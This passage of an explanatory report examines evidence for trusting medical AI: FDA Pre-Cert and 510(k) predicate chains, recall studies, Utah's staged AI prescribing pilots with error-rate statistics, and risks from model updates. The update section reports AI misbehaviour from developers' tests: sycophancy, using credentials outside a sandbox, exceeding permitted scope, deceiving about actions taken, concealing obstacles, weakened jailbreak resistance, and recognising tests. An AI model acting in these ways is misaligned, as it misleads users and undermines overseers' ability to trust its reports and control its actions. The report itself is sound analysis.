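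FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, quotes an expert who had warned FDA about its legal authority early on and felt vindicated. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* points out that the report gave no details of the framework FDA wanted. A new law could give FDA the authority it lacked, but it wouldn't make an appraisal of a developer better evidence about a product.

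### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the US market by a different shortcut, 510(k) clearance. The developer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on sale. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes this as showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

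FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, 159 through the 510(k) pathway and nine through De Novo, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo, so a developer has a good reason to look for a predicate.

The shortcut makes sense when two products do the same job in much the same way. A company with a new blood pressure cuff shouldn't have to prove again that measuring blood pressure is useful. But *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, stresses that equivalence only supports the view that a new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is unsafe or ineffective, the new device may have the same faults. The study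 cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that had been recalled.

Each newly cleared device can then become the predicate for another. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced these chains for 98 AI products that detect, diagnose or triage disease in medical images. In some cases, the product and its predicate looked for quite different things:

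| Predicate | What it looks for | Later device | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect | Bone fractures | Transpara | Breast lesions |
| Koios DS for Breast | Breast lesions | EchoGo Pro | Coronary artery disease |
| BoneView | Bone fractures | Critical Care | Collapsed lung |

Transpara became the most common predicate for later products of its type. The 25 products that help with diagnosis include 17 breast products, and about half of those 17 claimed equivalence to Transpara. A hospital that buys one of them may know that FDA found it equivalent to an established breast product, but Transpara's own chain of predicates begins with software for finding broken bones.

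A 510(k) submission usually includes some testing of the new product, so FDA didn't necessarily clear breast cancer software on the strength of fracture tests. Breast products can be accurate whatever their predicate was. Youssef and colleagues also found no mismatches among the 67 triage products or the six that only detect abnormalities. But a buyer may read more into the word "equivalent" than it means. Evidence that OsteoDetect finds fractures doesn't show that a later product finds tumours, so the buyer has to look at the later product's own tests. Those may be hard to find. Only 13 of the 98 products appeared in peer-reviewed publications, and more than half of the public summaries didn't explain how the developer had established the correct answers.

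Some predicate chains soon lead back to products without AI. Almarie and colleagues found that the devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which weren't AI-based. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) had found in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* that more than a third of the devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended directly from products without AI.

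Under Pre-Cert, FDA would have used its confidence in a company as evidence about that company's products, whereas under the 510(k) route it uses its confidence in one product as evidence about another, often from a different company. Both approaches can save FDA from repeating work, but a hospital can't learn from either how accurate a new AI product will be on its patients.

### Devices without published clinical tests

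In August 2024 researchers at the University of North Carolina published a study in *Nature Medicine* of the 521 AI devices that FDA had authorised from 1995 to 2022. They looked for clinical validation, which they defined as a test of safety and effectiveness on real patient data. MedTech Dive reports that they found none for 226 devices, or 43%. Another 144 had only retrospective tests, which used existing data or took place before doctors used the device in patient care. The remaining 148 with evidence had prospective tests, but only 22 of these were randomised trials. (The figures leave three devices unexplained.)

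Even a very basic test can count as "prospective." Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, the study's first author, told MedTech Dive that it would be enough for a doctor to use an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rate its usefulness from 1 to 5. He argued that such a test can reveal things that old data can't, such as an interface that doctors find hard to use. It can, but the rating wouldn't show whether the probe's readings were right.

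Chouffani El Fassi said that many of the devices in the 43% legally didn't need clinical validation data, and some companies may have unpublished tests. The figure therefore doesn't show that developers broke the rules or never tested those devices. But a hospital can't use unpublished tests, so it has to rely on the developer's word or on FDA clearance.

A more recent count looks even worse. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered clinical trials. Of those trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, three measured effects on workflow, and three measured outcomes that directly matter to patients, such as death or serious illness.

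The fall from 148 devices with prospective tests to 34 with registered trials doesn't show that evidence has disappeared, because Abulibdeh and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They also found trials through links in FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any without a link there, and they note that FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. A survival trial may be unnecessary for software that only measures an organ on a scan, but the lack of one is harder to excuse for software that changes which patients get treatment.

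### Recalls and publicly traded companies

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found more recalls among AI devices from companies listed on the stock market, although one might expect fewer if well-known companies reliably made better devices. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

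Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. They had about 33 recall events per 100 devices, compared with about 3 per 100 for other companies. The gap narrows when each recalled device counts only once. After adjusting for medical specialty, clinical validation and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of any recall were 5.9 times as high for a public company's device, with a wide plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6.

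These figures don't show that larger companies make worse devices, partly because "publicly traded" doesn't mean large. The study's public companies included smaller ones, and a private company can be very big.

People also have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. Suppose two products have the same fault, which appears once in every 10,000 scans. If hospitals use the first for 1,000 scans a year, there is about a 10% chance of the fault appearing that year. If they use the second for 100,000 scans, it will appear about ten times. The second is much more likely to be recalled, although the two are equally good. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for how many units each company had sold or how often hospitals used them.

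Each pairing of a recall number with a device counted as one event, so a single fault in a component shared by five products could count five times. A company with many similar products would then appear to have far more problems than a start-up with one product.

Some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors, but others involved physical or biochemical hazards. Muehlematter and colleagues, who studied an earlier group of devices, thought only a few recalls might have affected the AI itself. Big manufacturers may be more likely to sell AI inside scanners and laboratory machines, which can fail in many ways that software can't. A company that sells only software may be able to fix a fault with an update, and the study left out updates that weren't labelled as recalls.

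A recall can reflect well on a company because it shows that someone found the fault and acted on it. Companies with large safety departments may find more faults, and a company that never checks its device may never recall it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly might explain the difference, but they didn't test this and called for more research. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The study gives buyers a reason not to treat a stock market listing as a sign that a device will be free of recalls, but no reason to prefer an obscure developer.

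Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices with missing clinical study information. Their 903 devices probably overlap heavily with the 950, so the support is only partly independent. Companies that publish tests may also be more careful in other ways. Still, a hospital can check for a published clinical test before signing a contract, and this seems a better guide than the size of the company.

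### Approving updates in advance

Pre-Cert was partly an attempt to let good developers improve software without a new review each time. Another way to do this is a predetermined change control plan. When a developer first submits a device, it describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

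Suppose a company sells software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays and expects to retrain it every year with new images. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the pneumonia cases in a separate set of X-rays, without raising more false alarms than the current version. Only versions that meet both requirements can go to hospitals. Adding lung cancer detection would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

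FDA would then rely mainly on a test it had agreed to in advance, whereas under Pre-Cert it would have relied more on its opinion of the company. A famous developer and an unknown one could face the same 90% threshold. The agreed test is a much better basis for allowing quick updates because even small changes to an algorithm "can really change the effect" of a device, as Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive.

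The developer still has to run the tests honestly, and an update that passes them can perform worse at a particular hospital. Each hospital therefore needs to know when an update arrives and should repeat its local validation, even if the developer has followed its plan exactly.

Almarie and colleagues found such plans in the public summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice, and the agency's guidance on the plans was still new. Some developers may also have had no updates in mind that they could describe precisely enough to test in advance.

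## Utah's step-by-step trials of AI prescribing

Utah lets companies try AI systems that its rules would otherwise forbid, under supervision that loosens as results come in. In this kind of staged deployment, the developer builds a record on real patients while doctors check its work. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the developer is excellent, which FDA tried to do with Pre-Cert.

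Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign an agreement that waives a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency responsible for the rule also signs. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office stresses in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an agreement is not an endorsement.

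### Renewing old prescriptions

The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot gives health information and can connect users with a doctor. Utah and the company signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

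Under the original terms, a doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal said that its system had handled more than 14 million chats, which shows that it was popular. It also cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. When the pilot became public, Deseret News (2026) included the 99% figure among its key points. But Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new cough in urgent care is a different task from noticing that a heart drug no longer suits a patient who has taken it for years. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric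 Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a March analysis in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* found that the state had meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before deployment.

The first stage also covered too few patients for the number of drugs. Doctronic's list had nearly 200, including blood thinners, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Most of them could have been taking common blood pressure pills, and the AI would still have advanced to the next stage for every drug on the list. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

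### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it didn't settle whether the later stages, which the board had most reason to worry about, would be safe.

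The two sides may also have been comparing the AI with different standards. The board described what a doctor should do before renewing a prescription, while Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that questions every patient could be more careful than ordinary care, but neither side gave figures for how often this happens in Utah.

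The case for trying AI prescribing is reasonable. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. A renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, and a count of the AI's mistakes doesn't include that harm.

The early results were encouraging, but the state published few details. Slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system generally erred towards caution. The comparison is useful because it shows roughly how much agreement one could expect from another doctor. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctors checked renewals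 in advance for at least the first months, so these results mostly describe the AI's recommendations, not what happened to patients who relied on it alone.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app that costs from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug with serious side effects. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, exclusions the state calls "hard stops".

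A wrong choice from this list will usually do much less damage than a wrong blood thinner, which makes acne a sensible place to start. Nolla also hopes to free dermatologists for harder cases, including patients at risk of skin cancer. Some doctors object to autonomous prescribing of any drug. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that such tools shouldn't practise medicine autonomously, according to a news summary reposted on a web forum as *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

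The table compares Nolla's stages, as the same article describes them, with those of Doctronic and Legion Health. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot.

| Pilot | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
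| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients | A weekly sample |

Nolla's 500 patients may include the first 100. The state's own account of its acne and physical therapy pilots gives yet another set of terms. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10%. Before a pilot can advance to weekly reviews, doctors and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time "across hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops. A first stage of 100 patients would produce hundreds of cases only if many of them got several prescriptions, so the state may be describing a general policy rather than Nolla's exact terms.

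Legion must exceed 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second. The threshold for new prescriptions is lower, at 95%, which is odd because the state acknowledges that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. This may be because doctors often disagree harmlessly about which acne cream to try first, whereas a renewal is closer to a yes-or-no decision. If so, the state would learn more by counting dangerous disagreements separately from harmless ones.

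Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. The Utah office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from implying that Utah endorses it but allows factual statements, so Nolla can now also say that the state has authorised its product. Many patients will probably hear that as an endorsement.

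### What 100 clean cases show

If doctors check the AI's first 100 patients and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

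(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 3%, a run of 100 clean cases would happen only about 5% of the time, so a clean run is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3%. The limit isn't an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower.

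The last column below shows how easily a clean record can miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Cases with no errors | Upper limit on error rate | Chance of seeing no case of a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A limit of 0.6% after 500 patients is probably good enough for mild skin irritation, but it would be alarming for a fatal drug interaction, because it can't rule out six deaths per 1,000 patients. The number of cases in each stage should depend on the worst harm the drug could cause. By that standard, it makes sense for Nolla to have a shorter first stage than Doctronic.

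With a single error in 100 cases, the upper limit on the true error rate rises to about 4.7%. A 95% agreement threshold is looser still. In a 100-case test, a system that doctors would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true disagreement rate of 6% has about a 44% chance. Such a threshold screens out poor systems, but it can't reliably separate a fairly good one from a very good one.

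### What a clean record can miss

The rule of three works only if failures are visible when the doctor looks, and many harms appear later. A doctor who reviews a prescription on the day it is written can judge whether it was reasonable, but can't see whether the patient's skin will react badly three weeks later. A patient may also become pregnant months into treatment, when pregnancy at the start would have blocked the prescription. Someone has to contact patients again to find such problems, because a company that waits for complaints will probably hear about only some of them.

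Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only half, 100 clean reviews are consistent with an error rate as high as 6%, rather than 3%. Adding a second doctor who independently catches half of the errors would lower that limit to 4%, because together the two would catch three quarters. But if both see the same blurry photograph and the AI's confident recommendation, they may well make the same mistake.

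The relevant number of cases can also be much smaller than the total. Suppose 20 of Nolla's first 500 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, and the AI catches all 20. Only those 20 cases show how well it catches hard stops, so the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. (The rule of three, which is less exact for small numbers, gives 15%.) The state could learn much more by testing the system on a few hundred invented patients who should be turned away, before any real patients use it.

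Software errors also tend to cluster. If an AI gets the interaction between two drugs wrong, it may repeat the mistake with every patient who takes both, and the first 250 patients might include nobody on that combination. People who sign up in the first weeks may also be younger or healthier than later users, so even a perfect early record may not carry over.

Random sampling in the last stage is a weak safeguard against rare errors. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them dangerously wrong, and doctors review a random 10%. They have a one in ten chance of seeing that month's error. Over a year, they have a 28% chance of missing all 12. Sampling is better at detecting a general decline in quality, such as a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5%.

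### Who checks, and what stops a pilot

The doctors who review the prescriptions mostly work with the company running the pilot. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state include observations from its "in-house" physicians, and Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the doctors overseeing its pilot. These doctors have a professional duty to patients, and their reputations and licences are at stake, but their review isn't an independent evaluation. The state seems to recognise the problem. An outside evaluation of Doctronic was under way when the state prepared its slides for the board, and the state says outside auditors and academic health organisations review the pilots' decision logs.

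Before using its system with patients, a company must now pass reviews by outside clinicians, a working group from the medical board, and the licensing division, usually after several rounds of revisions. This is clearly better than the process the board complained about. But the state's public description lists no minimum test result that every system must reach before launch, and Doctronic's agreement didn't require a test on renewals before the pilot began. The office plans to have third-party evaluators vet new proposals, which could fill this gap if the evaluators test the systems themselves.

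The rules for slowing down are stronger for dramatic failures than for gradual ones. A company in the acne or physical therapy programme must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. A company that misses a benchmark can't advance. The office can also end any agreement at any time, for any reason. But Doctronic's original agreement listed what the company would measure, including how often its AI agreed with doctors, and set no passing score and no number of errors that would end the pilot. That left the decision to an office whose official aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation.

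The state could easily write a numerical stopping rule, such as requiring a return to full review if doctors find two or more serious errors in a block of 100 cases. If doctors catch every error, a system with a true error rate of 5% would trigger this rule in 96% of blocks, and one with a rate of 0.5% in only 9%. The exact numbers are debatable, but it is better to debate them before launch, when nobody yet knows whether the rule will hurt a popular service.

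Utah also relies on liability. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude responsibility for medical harm its AI causes, and companies in these programmes must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. Liability worked better than reputation in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, and it could be especially useful here because patients don't know these start-ups well and often can't tell a good prescription from a mediocre one. It works less well when a patient never finds out the AI was at fault.

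The stages also rely on the system staying the same while the count goes up. In its proposal, Doctronic promised regular updates to its safety settings and "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". Suppose doctors review 200 patients without finding an error, the company installs a new model version, and doctors find no errors in the next 50. The combined 250 would seem to limit the error rate to 1.2%, but the new version has handled only 50 of those patients, and on that evidence alone its error rate could be almost 6%. The earlier 200 may still be useful evidence if little has changed. Doctronic's original agreement has no rule for restarting the count after an update, and the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't address the problem for any pilot. In its slides for the medical board, the state listed oversight "across the full model lifecycle"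 only as one of several long-term ideas.

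## What happens when a trusted model is updated

Utah's problem with updates is common. A hospital that tested an AI system last year may still be relying on the result after the developer has changed the model. An update can improve a model at some tasks and make it worse at others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. On 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

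OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

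The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresh data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the combined effect.

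OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model, which covered personality and skills such as maths and coding, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on topics such as suicide. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version.

Some of the OpenAI staff who try out each new model by hand were concerned about the updated model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch.

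OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the vague unease of experienced testers. It went with the results, and later described this as "the wrong call". The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a feeling that something was slightly off gave the company nothing specific to fix. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for examples and checked how common the problem was.

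The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday early use had shown that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What a small trial can miss

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate it, so that its answers look better without being better. This makes sycophancy especially hard to catch in a user trial. OpenAI's trial measured whether users were pleased, using ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had also rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, so flattery could improve its scores in both training and the trial.

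A trial with ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but still no measure of how often it endorsed a bad idea.

A different measurement could have worked even on a small scale. OpenAI could have given both versions the same 200 conversations in which a user describes a reckless plan, and counted how often each version encouraged the plan. Staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches, but the developer also has to decide beforehand what to look for.

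After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and would block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It hadn't announced the update it rolled back because it expected the change to be small.

### How updates reach an institution

An institution that uses a chatbot through its ordinary app usually gets whatever version the developer is currently running. One that connects its own software to a model often has more control. In 2025, an OpenAI customer could request "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a fixed version from August 2024, or "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. The second option saves work, but the model can change without the institution doing anything.

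Developers eventually retire fixed versions of their models, and a customer's software may stop working if it hasn't switched to a newer model by the retirement date. Institutions therefore need to schedule their testing well before that date.

Many hospitals and law firms buy AI products from vendors that use another company's model. In OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the head of applied research at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, praised the model as "a significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks. This is useful information from people who have tried the model on legal work, but a law firm whose vendor switches models still needs to know when the switch happens and whether results on the firm's own tasks have improved.

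Even an unchanged model can behave differently if the software around it changes. OpenAI's first fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o was a new system prompt, with no change to the model. A vendor can also change which documents a research tool retrieves or which requests its safeguards block. The buyer should therefore ask the vendor to report changes to the whole product, not only to the model.

### How far versions differ

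Some updates change a model's behavior a great deal. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos models in a sandbox, a closed environment that it had deliberately weakened so that a model could reach things it wasn't supposed to use. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, about 13 times the 3.1% rate for Mythos 5.2, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The test was designed to make this easy, so the figures don't show how often either model would do it at work. But a buyer who assumed that the two models behave much alike would have been wrong.

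Not every measure improved steadily. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which came between the two, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the apparent improvement in the sandbox could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though nothing published shows how much.

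Product names are a poor guide to which model a product uses or how it behaves. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 share a name but behaved very differently in the sandbox.

Updates to OpenAI's models have also made their behavior worse in some cases and better in others. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI said that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. As with sycophancy, the company then built a new test after the failure had happened. The test used difficult or impossible tasks and drew on what OpenAI had learned from an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards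 it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release the next version, Astra 6.1. It was reportedly more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. The decision is to OpenAI's credit, and it fits the company's 2025 promise to block launches over deception. It also shows that an excellent result for one version doesn't guarantee the same for the next, even at the same company in the same month.

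OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, substantially reduced these omissions, but buyers who use the models in other software may not have those instructions.

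This fault could easily matter more to an institution than the average score. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's last five test results, and one of the files won't open. A nurse can find the missing result if the summary mentions the problem, but may assume there was nothing else to report if it covers only the other four.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other changes from the system card. OpenAI saw some loss of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are falling behind. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, since a model that recognises a test might also behave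 well outside one.

All of these comparisons come from developers' reports of changes they thought worth mentioning, so they can't show what share of updates make a model worse. Most concern behaviour such as honesty and doing only what is permitted, and none measures whether an update improved or worsened a hospital's predictions or a law firm's research.

### Why a long record helps so little

An invented example shows how much an institution should discount a good record after an update. Suppose a hospital has used a model on 10,000 cases without a failure. By the rule of three its failure rate is at most about 0.03%, and the hospital cautiously uses that figure. The developer then replaces the model. The hospital is 90% sure that the new version is as good as the old one, and thinks that it will fail in 5% of cases if it is not. The expected failure rate is

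0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.027% + 0.5% ≈ 0.53%.

That is almost 18 times the old rate, and about 95% of it comes from the doubt about the change. If the hospital had 100,000 clean cases with the old version, the expected rate would still be 0.50%. Testing the new version helps much more, because every clean case makes it less likely that the new version is the bad one:

| Evidence | Chance that the new version is worse | Expected failure rate |
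|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean cases with the old version | 10% | 0.53% |
| 100,000 clean cases with the old version | 10% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 with the old version and 10 with the new | 6.3% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 with the old version and 50 with the new | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 with the old version and 100 with the new | 0.07% | 0.03% |

The hospital uses Bayes' rule to get the third column. A version that fails 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of handling 100 cases without a failure, while a version as good as the old one has a 97% chance. So after 100 cases without a failure, the hospital can be almost certain it doesn't have the bad version.

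The result depends on how often the bad version fails. If it fails in only 0.5% of cases, the expected failure rate starts lower, at 0.08%, but 100 cases without a failure reduce it only to 0.06%. A short test detects large declines in quality much more reliably than small ones.

The 90% is also a guess. A hospital that was only 50% sure of the new version would start with an expected rate of 2.5%. Even 90% may be too optimistic for a buyer who cares about many different tasks, since so many of the updates above made something worse.

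### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how far a good history can support trust in software. A component is "proven in use" if it has worked for long enough without failing that engineers can rely on its history as evidence. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, for example, engineers need about 460,000 hours without a failure, which is 53 years for one machine or one year for 53 identical machines in similar conditions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines why testing alone can support only modest claims about software that must be extremely reliable.

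Popular AI models build up experience quickly. Doctronic, for example, had 14 million chats to cite. But an argument from past experience works only if people notice the failures, the system stays the same and the new work resembles the old.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied what happens when the system doesn't stay the same. They imagined an assessor who knows the old system's failure rate, *p*, and has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. The assessor has no idea how bad the new system would be otherwise, so in the worst case it fails every time. The expected failure rate is then at most

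*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1.

This is the hospital's calculation with 100% in place of 5%. If the old failure rate is 0.1% and the assessor is 90% confident in the change, the limit is about 10%. If the assessor is also only 99% sure that the old rate is as low as 0.1%, the limit rises to 11%.

Ten failure-free tests of the new system reduce that 11% to 0.5%, because a system that fails every time can't pass even one test. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is close to 0.1%, but under these assumptions no amount of further testing can bring it below that figure. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can be excessive, and suggest using the method partly to check whether a more optimistic argument depends on confidence that nobody can justify.

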